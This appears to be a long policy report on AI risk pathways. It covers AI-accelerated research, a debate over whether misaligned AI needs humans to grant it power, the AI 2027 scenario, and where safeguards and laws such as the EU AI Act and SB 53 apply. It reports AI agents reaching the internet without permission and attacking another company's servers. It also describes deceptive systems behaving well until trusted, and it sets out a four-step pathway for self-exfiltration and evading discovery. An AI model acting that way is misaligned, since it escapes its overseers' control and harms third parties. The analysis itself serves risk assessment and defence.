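Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. That could be true even if the index rises at a steady rate. Suppose the first of ten generations of models takes six months to develop, and AI assistance makes each generation 10% quicker to develop than the last. The ten generations would take about 39 months instead of 60. But if each generation were also 11% harder to develop than the last, the two effects would cancel and every generation would still take about six months, whereas progress would slow without AI assistance.

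Frequent releases don't show how fast research is moving either, since a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The October finding is better evidence of that pace than a general remark in an interview, because it came from measurements in a safety report.

METR reached a different result at another laboratory, Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change.

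These estimates are uncertain. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure, which are that earlier measurements underrated Anthropic's models or that those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

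Outsiders can't easily check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also differ in how much they actually gain from AI, and they measure progress on different indexes. The two findings fit a modest acceleration across the industry that is larger at some laboratories than others.

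In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What still limits automated research

Coding is only part of research. If a share c of the work is coding, AI makes that part s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

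1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times as fast. With coding at half of the work and AI making it eight times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding could only double the pace. If coding were a quarter of the work, the eightfold gain would speed up research by less than a third. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about the bottleneck outside coding, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The limit also moves if AI gets better at the remaining work, such as choosing which ideas to test.

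For the same reason, the amount of code a laboratory produces is a poor measure of its progress. A laboratory could write several times as much code and still make discoveries at the same rate as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code, the number of experiments, how researchers spend their time and an index of model capability. It describes the performance of the company's coding agents as uneven.

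Experiments need computing power, which AI cannot produce by writing code. A laboratory might have enough chips for 100 experiments a month, of which ten produce something useful. If AI allowed the staff to design 300 experiments a month, 200 would have to wait. AI could still help by choosing better experiments, so that 15 in 100 were useful, or by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Those gains could be large, but they are harder to achieve than faster coding. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and open-ended research may be harder to speed up.

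Because laboratories need chips, the rest of the world also has some influence over them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and few companies could sustain that spending without customers, or investors who expect customers. If most organisations refused to use AI, laboratories would eventually have less money for research. But the effect would take years, and it would not stop a laboratory from using the chips it already had.

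Staff review is a different kind of limit because a laboratory can relax it at any time. People can read only so many code changes a day, so requiring human review slows a company down but gives it a chance to catch mistakes. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight to reduce the risks from more capable systems. Google could still lower the 88% by letting its models make more changes unaided, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did so because the models had become reliable or because a competitor was ahead.

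## Must people hand power to a misaligned AI before it can cause a catastrophe?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though nobody outside OpenAI had chosen to use them. The damage was limited, though, and a catastrophe would take far more power than those agents had. Catastrophe here means deaths on a vast scale or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

People could give a misaligned AI the power to cause a catastrophe by putting it in charge of research laboratories, weapons or public services. If the AI has no other way to get that power, people can prevent the catastrophe by refusing to hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor think most organisations would refuse in time, but the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), thinks a few bold adopters could be enough to cause disaster for everyone.

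### The two arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has four premises.

1. AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, not while developers are building it.
2. Organisations give a system authority over important decisions only after it has done well in less important work.
3. A badly misaligned system would misbehave in the less important work, and its owners would shut it down or redesign it.
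4. A system might behave well only to win trust, but such deception is an engineering problem that developers can address by testing and monitoring.

If all four claims are true, a badly misaligned system never gets enough authority to cause a catastrophe. The fourth is important because the third covers only systems that misbehave openly.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Together with the group's scenario, the reply makes a rival argument.

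1. The boldest adopters set the pace at which AI spreads, not the most cautious.
2. The adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military.
3. A capable misaligned system could behave well until people trusted it.
4. Once in use, it could influence later decisions, including decisions about its own authority.

In this argument, people still hand over the power. The two sides disagree about how many people must do so and whether they would realise what they were doing.

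### Does good behaviour in minor work predict the rest?

Early tests should catch a system that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. They expect systems like this to prove useless in the real world before they become dangerous.

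Their essay also gives an example of testing that failed. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Tests can miss problems that testers don't anticipate. But the failure was obvious once people used the chatbot, and little was at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to expose failures in this way.

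A deceptive system is harder to catch. Suppose one system in ten is badly misaligned, and that a misaligned system misbehaves in 5% of minor tasks while a sound one never does. A misaligned system then has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 tasks without misbehaving. After 100 clean tasks, an organisation could lower its estimate of the risk that a system is misaligned from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if misaligned systems always behave well when the stakes are low, the 100 tasks provide no evidence either way, and the risk is still 10%. If only half of misaligned systems always behave well at low stakes, the risk is about 5%.

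To deceive people in this way, a system has to distinguish low stakes from high ones. Mythos 5 often failed to do so in the AISI test, where it treated real people as part of a simulation. A system that confuses tests with reality might also misbehave in a realistic test and reveal that it is misaligned. Testers cannot count on such mistakes, because more capable systems may make fewer of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have advantages too. They can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add protections outside the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less confident. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Cotra says nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful systems might try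 to undermine human control.

An organisation can protect itself even if it cannot detect deception. A bank doesn't let one trusted employee move unlimited sums, and it can restrict an AI system in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and adding automatic stops. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful for systems of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable ones. It compares the problem to that of the CIA, which presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are working for Russia.

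### Who has to say yes?

The AI Futures Project's main example of a bold adopter is the social network X. In 2025 X released an untested update to its built-in chatbot, Grok. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise implies that people should have trusted Grok somewhat less after such a failure. But they had in mind more consequential authority than answering questions on a social network, and X did withdraw the chatbot within hours.

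The group also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year before the equivalent step in *AI 2027*.

These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this objection about medicine in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Most doctors in one survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Similarly, an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a report has not given it any power to act.

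A more serious gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that they leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay, but the gap matters because armed forces control weapons and may expect a rival to adopt AI first. The AI Futures Project adds that the US military depends on AI from civilian companies, so the government may hesitate to restrain those companies even when it sees a danger.

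AI laboratories are an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a laboratory can adopt its own systems without persuading a customer. Safety failures have ruined companies in other industries, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that deployed aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo. An AI developer might also lose business after an accident, but that wouldn't protect anyone if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

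### Can persuasion turn the decision into a formality?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think existing tests provide little evidence about this. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, tested whether models could persuade people to believe a claim or give a £20 bonus to charity. People give up nothing by believing a claim, and they often give to charity anyway.

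The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit on how persuasive AI can be. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village could not have predicted how persuasive Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be. This is a fair objection to placing the limit at the level of the most persuasive people so far, but it is not evidence that AI will surpass them.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their prediction may not offer much protection, because a misaligned system might only need to encourage a belief its users already hold, not persuade them to act against their interests. A general who thinks a rival is about to deploy AI may believe that deploying it first is the safest choice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described AI companies as wanting to build superintelligence (AI far more capable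 than people) before China does.

People can also approve a system's decisions without considering them properly. If an AI system makes 1,000 proposals a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviewer can check only 96 in eight hours. The organisation must hire about ten more reviewers, slow the system down, or let someone approve proposals unread. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring human approval of every action usually fails for this reason. Either the reviewer approves everything without scrutiny, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring, which let people concentrate on unusual cases.

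The risk also depends on how many people must approve. Suppose ten officials are considering whether to give a system more authority, and it has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If any one official can approve the change alone, the chance of approval is 65%. If all ten have to agree, it is one in ten billion. The second figure is much too low if the same AI briefs all ten, because one piece of misleading evidence could convince them all.

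Second Thoughts reduces the dispute to a prediction that there is no quick route to AI so capable that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and people's choice about whether to keep supervising AI when it is tempting not to. It points out that capable AI would itself influence that choice.

### What could an AI do without hands?

An AI system with internet access can steal data or money, damage computer networks and pay people to do things, but it cannot repair a power station. The table shows how much each aim depends on the physical world.

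| Aim | What the system needs beyond computers | Who could stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Steal money or data | Nothing | The owners' security staff |
| Disrupt a hospital or water supply | Nothing, if a network controls the equipment | Operators who can disconnect it or run it by hand |
| Make a biological weapon | Materials, equipment and skilled laboratory work | Suppliers, laboratory staff and DNA companies |
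| Keep running without people | Electricity, spare parts, new chips and robots to maintain everything | Governments, investors, builders and factory owners |

It therefore takes much less for an AI to destroy things than to replace people. If an AI killed most of humanity before it had robots to keep the power on, it would soon lose electricity. A system that planned ahead and needed to survive would presumably wait until it had them, but any other system would have no reason to delay.

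An AI system could hire people online to do some of the physical work, and they might not know that their employer was an AI. Each person could refuse, but they would be deciding whether to take a job, not whether to adopt AI. The obstacles to making a biological weapon, described earlier, would still apply.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that building robots and refitting factories is harder than spreading software, but thinks AI could overcome these barriers by giving technical advice and helping to get through bureaucracy. Much depends on how fast the number of robots grows. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million requires about ten doublings. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, and two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide suggests why the slower rate may be more realistic. Many limits on AI lie outside the system,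 such as the need for someone to mine metal and connect factories to the grid, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

### Who decides what in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its AI agents. The scenario has two endings, and the table covers the one in which humanity dies out.

| When | What happens | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to early 2027 | OpenBrain uses its agents to speed up its own AI research | The company |
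| February 2027 | China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 | The Chinese government |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public | The company and its customers |
| October 2027 | Despite signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, OpenBrain keeps using it | A small committee of company and government officials |
| Late 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own aims | The company, which lets Agent-4 do the work |
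| 2028 | Agent-5 advises the government and armed forces, and robot factories multiply | Political leaders, the military and many businesses |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other instead of defending their own countries | Nobody |
| 2030 | The AI systems no longer need people and kill them | Nobody |

People choose to use or extend AI at every step until 2029. The scenario therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has to get its power from people, but it also shows how few people might be involved. The public release in July brings in money and changes public opinion, but Agent-4 would probably be just as misaligned without it. A committee makes the October decision. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and people keep control of AI, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

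The industrial build-up of 2028 needs far more cooperation. Somebody has to provide land, machines, electricity and permits, and thousands of businesses have to take part. Slow adoption could help most at this stage. By then, however, Agent-5 is advising the government, businesses are making money, and leaders are afraid of falling behind China. People could still refuse, but they would have to reject advice that had served them well so far.

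Real developers could add decision points that OpenBrain lacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to one on 30 November 2026 (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay would give researchers time to study each new model before it helped build the next. It would not have changed the outcome in October 2027, because the fictional committee already had evidence of misalignment and decided to continue.

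### A scenario in which nobody grants authority

Suppose instead that a misaligned model takes the power it needs. Its developer trains and tests it internally but never releases it or puts it in charge of anything. To cause a catastrophe, the model then has to do four things.

1. It gets copies of itself onto computers outside the company.
2. The copies steal or earn enough to pay for more computing power.
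3. They avoid discovery while they prepare.
4. They cause a catastrophe, either through computer networks or by paying people to do the physical work.

There is some evidence for the first two steps. OpenAI's agents reached the internet and ran code on another company's servers, although that is a smaller step than copying a model's weights out. In the Palisade experiments, open-weight models copied themselves between machines that researchers had prepared. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) interpret the summer's events as an early sign of this danger.

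Avoiding discovery looks harder. If defenders had a 5% chance of finding the copies on any given day, the copies would have a 21% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days and almost no chance of lasting a year. If the daily chance were 0.1%, they would have a 69% chance of lasting the year. The copies would therefore be more likely to stay hidden through a quick attack than through a long project such as building factories.

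The evidence on discovery is mixed. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers considered the July intrusion noisy and stoppable. But Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the Claude incidents described earlier. Discovery also doesn't guarantee removal, since defenders might find one copy and miss the others.

No incident or experiment has come close to the fourth step. To kill people on a vast scale, the copies would have to get past the physical obstacles in the table above or find a network attack far more destructive than any so far. To take permanent control, they would eventually need industry as well. At that point, they might offer their services to a government or company under a false identity. The scenario would then depend on adoption again, though one willing host might be enough.

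This pathway would start as single-actor, because one developer chose to train and run the model, and would become self-spreading once the copies could sustain themselves. It is possible in principle and requires fewer human mistakes than the scenario in *AI 2027*, but the AI would have to be extremely capable to cause a catastrophe because it would start with little authority. A system that already ran a country's defences could cause one with more ordinary abilities.

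### How the two camps have changed their positions

Both sides have revised their views since 2025. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor still wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* called that view "deeply wrong", though its writer thought their policy conclusions might be correct for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement.

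Two months later, they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found few. The five agreed that alignment was unsolved and that tests often miss misalignment. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They opposed letting current AI systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They also agreed that rapid, secret gains in AI capability would be dangerous.

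This agreement narrows the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor no longer rely on tests to catch a deceptive system, and the *AI 2027* group accepts that withholding authority is useful, at least for now. The agreement does not settle whether organisations will follow the advice.

They still disagreed about strong AGI, the statement's term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can build it only gradually, by learning from use in the real world. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could follow quickly once AI automates AI research. Their median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

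In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid its own scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox says the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on a deal between the United States and China that each can verify. The group therefore still thinks people can refuse, but the important refusal would happen in the laboratory, years before most organisations would have to decide whether to hand power to AI.

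The same month, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the original framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan made the larger revision after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that their essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

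These admissions weaken the first premise of their argument and, in part, the second. If harm can arise during development, outside adopters cannot prevent all of it by being cautious. If leading developers neglect basic precautions, other organisations might too. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, although known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

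They have not accepted the rival argument. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue behaviour became visible while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. If this pattern continues, people will get several warnings before a catastrophe. The incidents are evidence for that, but they are a biased sample, because a system that hid its tracks successfully would not be on the list.

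### What would favour each side?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people also called a coronavirus pandemic too speculative in early 2020, when it made sense to prepare for one. Even a 2% chance of an asteroid impact would be a good reason to act if the measurements might come too late, so the comparison doesn't justify waiting. But it does raise the question of which measurements would clarify the risk from misalignment.

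| Subject | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Independent testers reliably find hidden misbehaviour that researchers have planted in models | A model passes every test, then misbehaves after gaining real authority |
| Response to failure | Organisations take authority away from systems that misbehave | Organisations extend it anyway because competitors do |
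| Persuasion | AI does no better than skilled people when the listener has a lot to lose | AI does much better, even with experts who expect manipulation |
| AI research | Progress slows until developers learn from real-world use | Abilities rise quickly in many fields with little outside use |
| Physical production | Robots and factories spread at ordinary industrial speed | AI-run factories double their output every few months |

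The clearest evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe without people giving it any authority would be copies of a model that paid for their own computing power and survived determined attempts to remove them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sorts warning signs into five levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in live use. The July attack is difficult to place because it began in an evaluation but reached another company's live servers. Treating evaluations as the milder case could therefore understate how serious this kind of incident is.

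Deception is the hardest subject in the table to measure, because a system that is waiting to be trusted has the same clean record as one that deserves trust. Years of good behaviour in minor work would be strong evidence that a system isn't clumsily misaligned, but only weak evidence that it isn't deceptive. Researchers can partly address this by planting misbehaviour in a system and checking whether testers find it. The results are less informative about more capable systems, which might hide their aims in ways nobody thought to plant.

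## Where should safeguards go for each kind of pathway?

A safeguard can stop a harm only if it acts on a decision or physical step that the pathway to that harm requires. California could keep Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways because the company needed a permit, but a permit system would not stop a computer worm, because the worm's author would not apply for one.

### Testing the principle

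The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this principle. The filters in OpenAI's products could not protect Hugging Face, because the agents were running in an internal test with those filters off. Hugging Face's security helped, since the agents had to get into its servers to do any damage there. Physical steps such as ordering DNA can be guarded the same way, because a supplier can refuse the order.

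Many pathways have alternative routes, so blocking one can prevent less harm than it appears to. Suppose 100 criminals each plan one attack, 60 using a model on its developer's servers and 40 using open weights. If the developer bans all 60 but 45 of them switch to open weights, the ban prevents only 15% of the attacks, rather than 60%.

Punishment comes after the harm, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that its main effect comes earlier, when the threat of a penalty deters people from acting. That threat cannot deter a worm that is already spreading. Incident reports don't block any step by themselves. They help only if whoever receives them can act at a later step, for instance by repairing a flaw before the next attack.

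Training the model is the one step every pathway shares. A safeguard at that step could in principle cover all of them, but it would have to bind every developer able to train a comparable model, and it would not cover models that already exist.

### Safeguards by pathway

The table applies the principle to seven pathways. A safeguard is rated "strong" if it acts on a step the pathway needs and somebody has the power to use it, even if it does not always work. The ratings are judgements based on the cases described earlier.

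| Pathway | At the developer | At release | In shared infrastructure | At the adopter | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an occupation (adoption-dependent) | Weak | Weak: delays it | None | Strong: taxes, hiring subsidies | Strong: income support, retraining |
| AI in place of officials and soldiers (adoption-dependent) | Weak: another supplier may step in | Weak | None | Strong: laws on what they may delegate | Weak if citizens have lost their influence |
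| Worm made of instructions (adoption-dependent) | Moderate: models that resist it | Weak | Strong: email filters | Strong: no sending without approval | Strong: supplier switches off sending |
| Attack using a hosted model (single-actor) | Moderate: refusals | Strong: account bans | Strong: patches, filters | None | Moderate: arrests, backups |
| Attack using open weights (single-actor) | Weak: users can remove refusals | Strong, but only before publication | Strong: patches, filters | None | Moderate: arrests, backups |
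| Accident in a developer's internal use (single-actor) | Strong: monitoring, power to stop | None | Moderate: other companies' security | None | Moderate: liability |
| Worm carrying open weights (self-spreading) | Weak: users can remove refusals | Strong, but only before publication | Strong: patches, divided networks | None | Weak unless removal outpaces copying |

A safeguard against the loss of an occupation could apply to the adopting firm when it buys an AI system or when it decides whom to hire. A rule on purchases would miss a team of eight that uses private chatbot accounts to do the work of nine. A subsidy for hiring juniors would still apply when that team's manager decides whether to fill the ninth job. But subsidies are expensive because they also pay for people whom firms would have hired anyway. In Raymond and Dillon's study, Copilot cut technical hiring from about 55 people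 a quarter to 39. If a subsidy restored all 16 lost hires, the government would pay for 55 hires to gain 16, so each additional hire would cost about 3.4 times the subsidy per hire.

Shared infrastructure can protect against an attack by one person whichever model the attacker uses. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model that helps write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider is better placed to detect suspicious patterns. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 emails and one in 20 people who see one falls for it. There are 500 victims without a filter and five with a filter that stops 99% of the emails. If AI lets the criminal send 100,000 emails, the same filter leaves 50 victims, and it has to stop 99.9%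 to bring the number back to five. Existing defences may therefore be the right kind but still need to improve.

When a worm carries its own model, the developer's last chance to refuse its use is when deciding whether to release the model. Guan and colleagues note that their worm needed no commercial AI service, which made a provider's refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant". It also ran on its victims' computers, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing, and higher prices for AI services would not have slowed it.

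One developer's decision to withhold its weights helps only if the worm's author can't get similar weights elsewhere. If ten developers had comparable models and each independently had a 90% chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all ten would do so would be 35%. The models in the worm experiments are already public. Withholding weights could prevent more capable worms in future, but protection against worms that use the public models depends on repairing machines and removing copies. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find flaws and patch them.

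### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties to two events. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), a copy of the legal text, defines both. The first, "placing on the market", means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. The second, "putting into service", means supplying a system for its first use, either to the organisation that will deploy it or "for own use in the Union". Companies based outside the EU have the same duties if they do either in the EU.

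The strictest duties depend on how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It also lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications or manages workers. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation that turns another company's system into a high-risk one takes on the original provider's duties.

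Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the implementation difficulties to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself more time.

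Even when they apply, the high-risk rules will do little about job losses. They rightly target the adopter, but they cover how an employer uses AI on people, not whether it replaces them. A company that sorts job applications with AI will have to meet the high-risk requirements, but those requirements don't cover a decision to stop advertising junior jobs because AI does the work.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. A model can stay internal for months, as GPT-4 did for half a year before OpenAI released it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the question as open but argues that the Act often applies. The Act's phrase "for own use" suggests that a developer puts a system into service when its staff start using it in the EU.

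The main objection is that general-purpose models, unlike complete AI systems, come under the Act only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo replies that, under one of the recitals explaining the Act's purpose, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

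The Act also has two research exemptions, which the July amendments left unchanged. One covers systems and models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research and development. Under Pistillo's narrow reading, a general model that also helps build products would probably not qualify. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

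The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack would probably fall under the second exemption, at least for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release. Developers of the most capable models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but that duty is easier to apply to a model planned for release than to one that isn't. In any case, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

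### What California's SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

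Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and kept the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A developer must report a loss of control within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

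The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to it, which state senator Scott Wiener considers a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked California in August to strengthen it.

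A duty to report near misses might have helped. OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. With a 15-day reporting deadline, the state would have known by mid-June. California's motor vehicle regulator could act on Waymo's near misses, but it also had the power to change the company's permit. A report to an office that cannot stop a test would achieve less.

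ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for their published commitments, but they write those commitments themselves, so a cautious company could expose itself to more legal risk than a careless one. Still, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

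### What the US government did in June 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

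The government was able to have the models withdrawn because they ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late. A review before release also misses internal use, such as the tests OpenAI began a week after Anthropic's models returned, which led to the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot check whether the government tests for the right dangers. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

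| Law or action | What triggers it | Pathways it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing on the market, putting into service and particular uses | Job losses, accidents in early tests, criminals and worms using open weights |
| California's SB 53 | Developing very advanced models, including for internal use | Job losses, accidents that injure nobody, criminals and worms using existing open weights |
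| Federal review framework | A developer's plan to release a leading model | Job losses, accidents in internal use, misuse of models already published |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | A government order about particular models | Job losses, accidents in internal use, misuse of other developers' models |

These measures do little about the loss of an occupation, but that is not necessarily a flaw, because governments can use taxes, subsidies and unemployment benefits, none of which needs a legal definition of AI. Ordinary criminal law likewise covers a person who breaks into a hospital's computers, with or without AI. The larger gap is accidents in internal use, because developers can usually prevent them and outsiders have little opportunity to.

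### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues assume that a dangerous capability will eventually spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Measures at the first two stages change what AI can do or who can get it. They use the term "adaptation" for measures at the other three. They compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

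Adaptation can take three forms. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive. Defence stops an attempted harmful use from succeeding. Remedy limits the consequences if the attempt succeeds. The table applies these forms to an attack on essential services and to over-reliance on AI for important decisions, using examples from the paper.

| Measure | Attack on essential services | AI making high-stakes decisions |
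|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Limits on automation until systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defend | AI that finds and patches flaws | Human approval and audits |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, compensation | Removing harmful systems from important roles |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and do not claim that each would work. A remedy for job loss could, in principle, pay a displaced worker more than the old job did. Money would be less help to a graduate who never gets a first job and the experience that comes with it.

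The scheme is harder to apply to a self-spreading pathway. It treats use, initial harm and impact as a sequence, but each machine a worm infects goes on to attack others, so the sequence starts again. A hospital that restores its files without repairing the flaw could be infected again the next day. Defence therefore has to come before most of the remedy and reach other organisations' machines as well.

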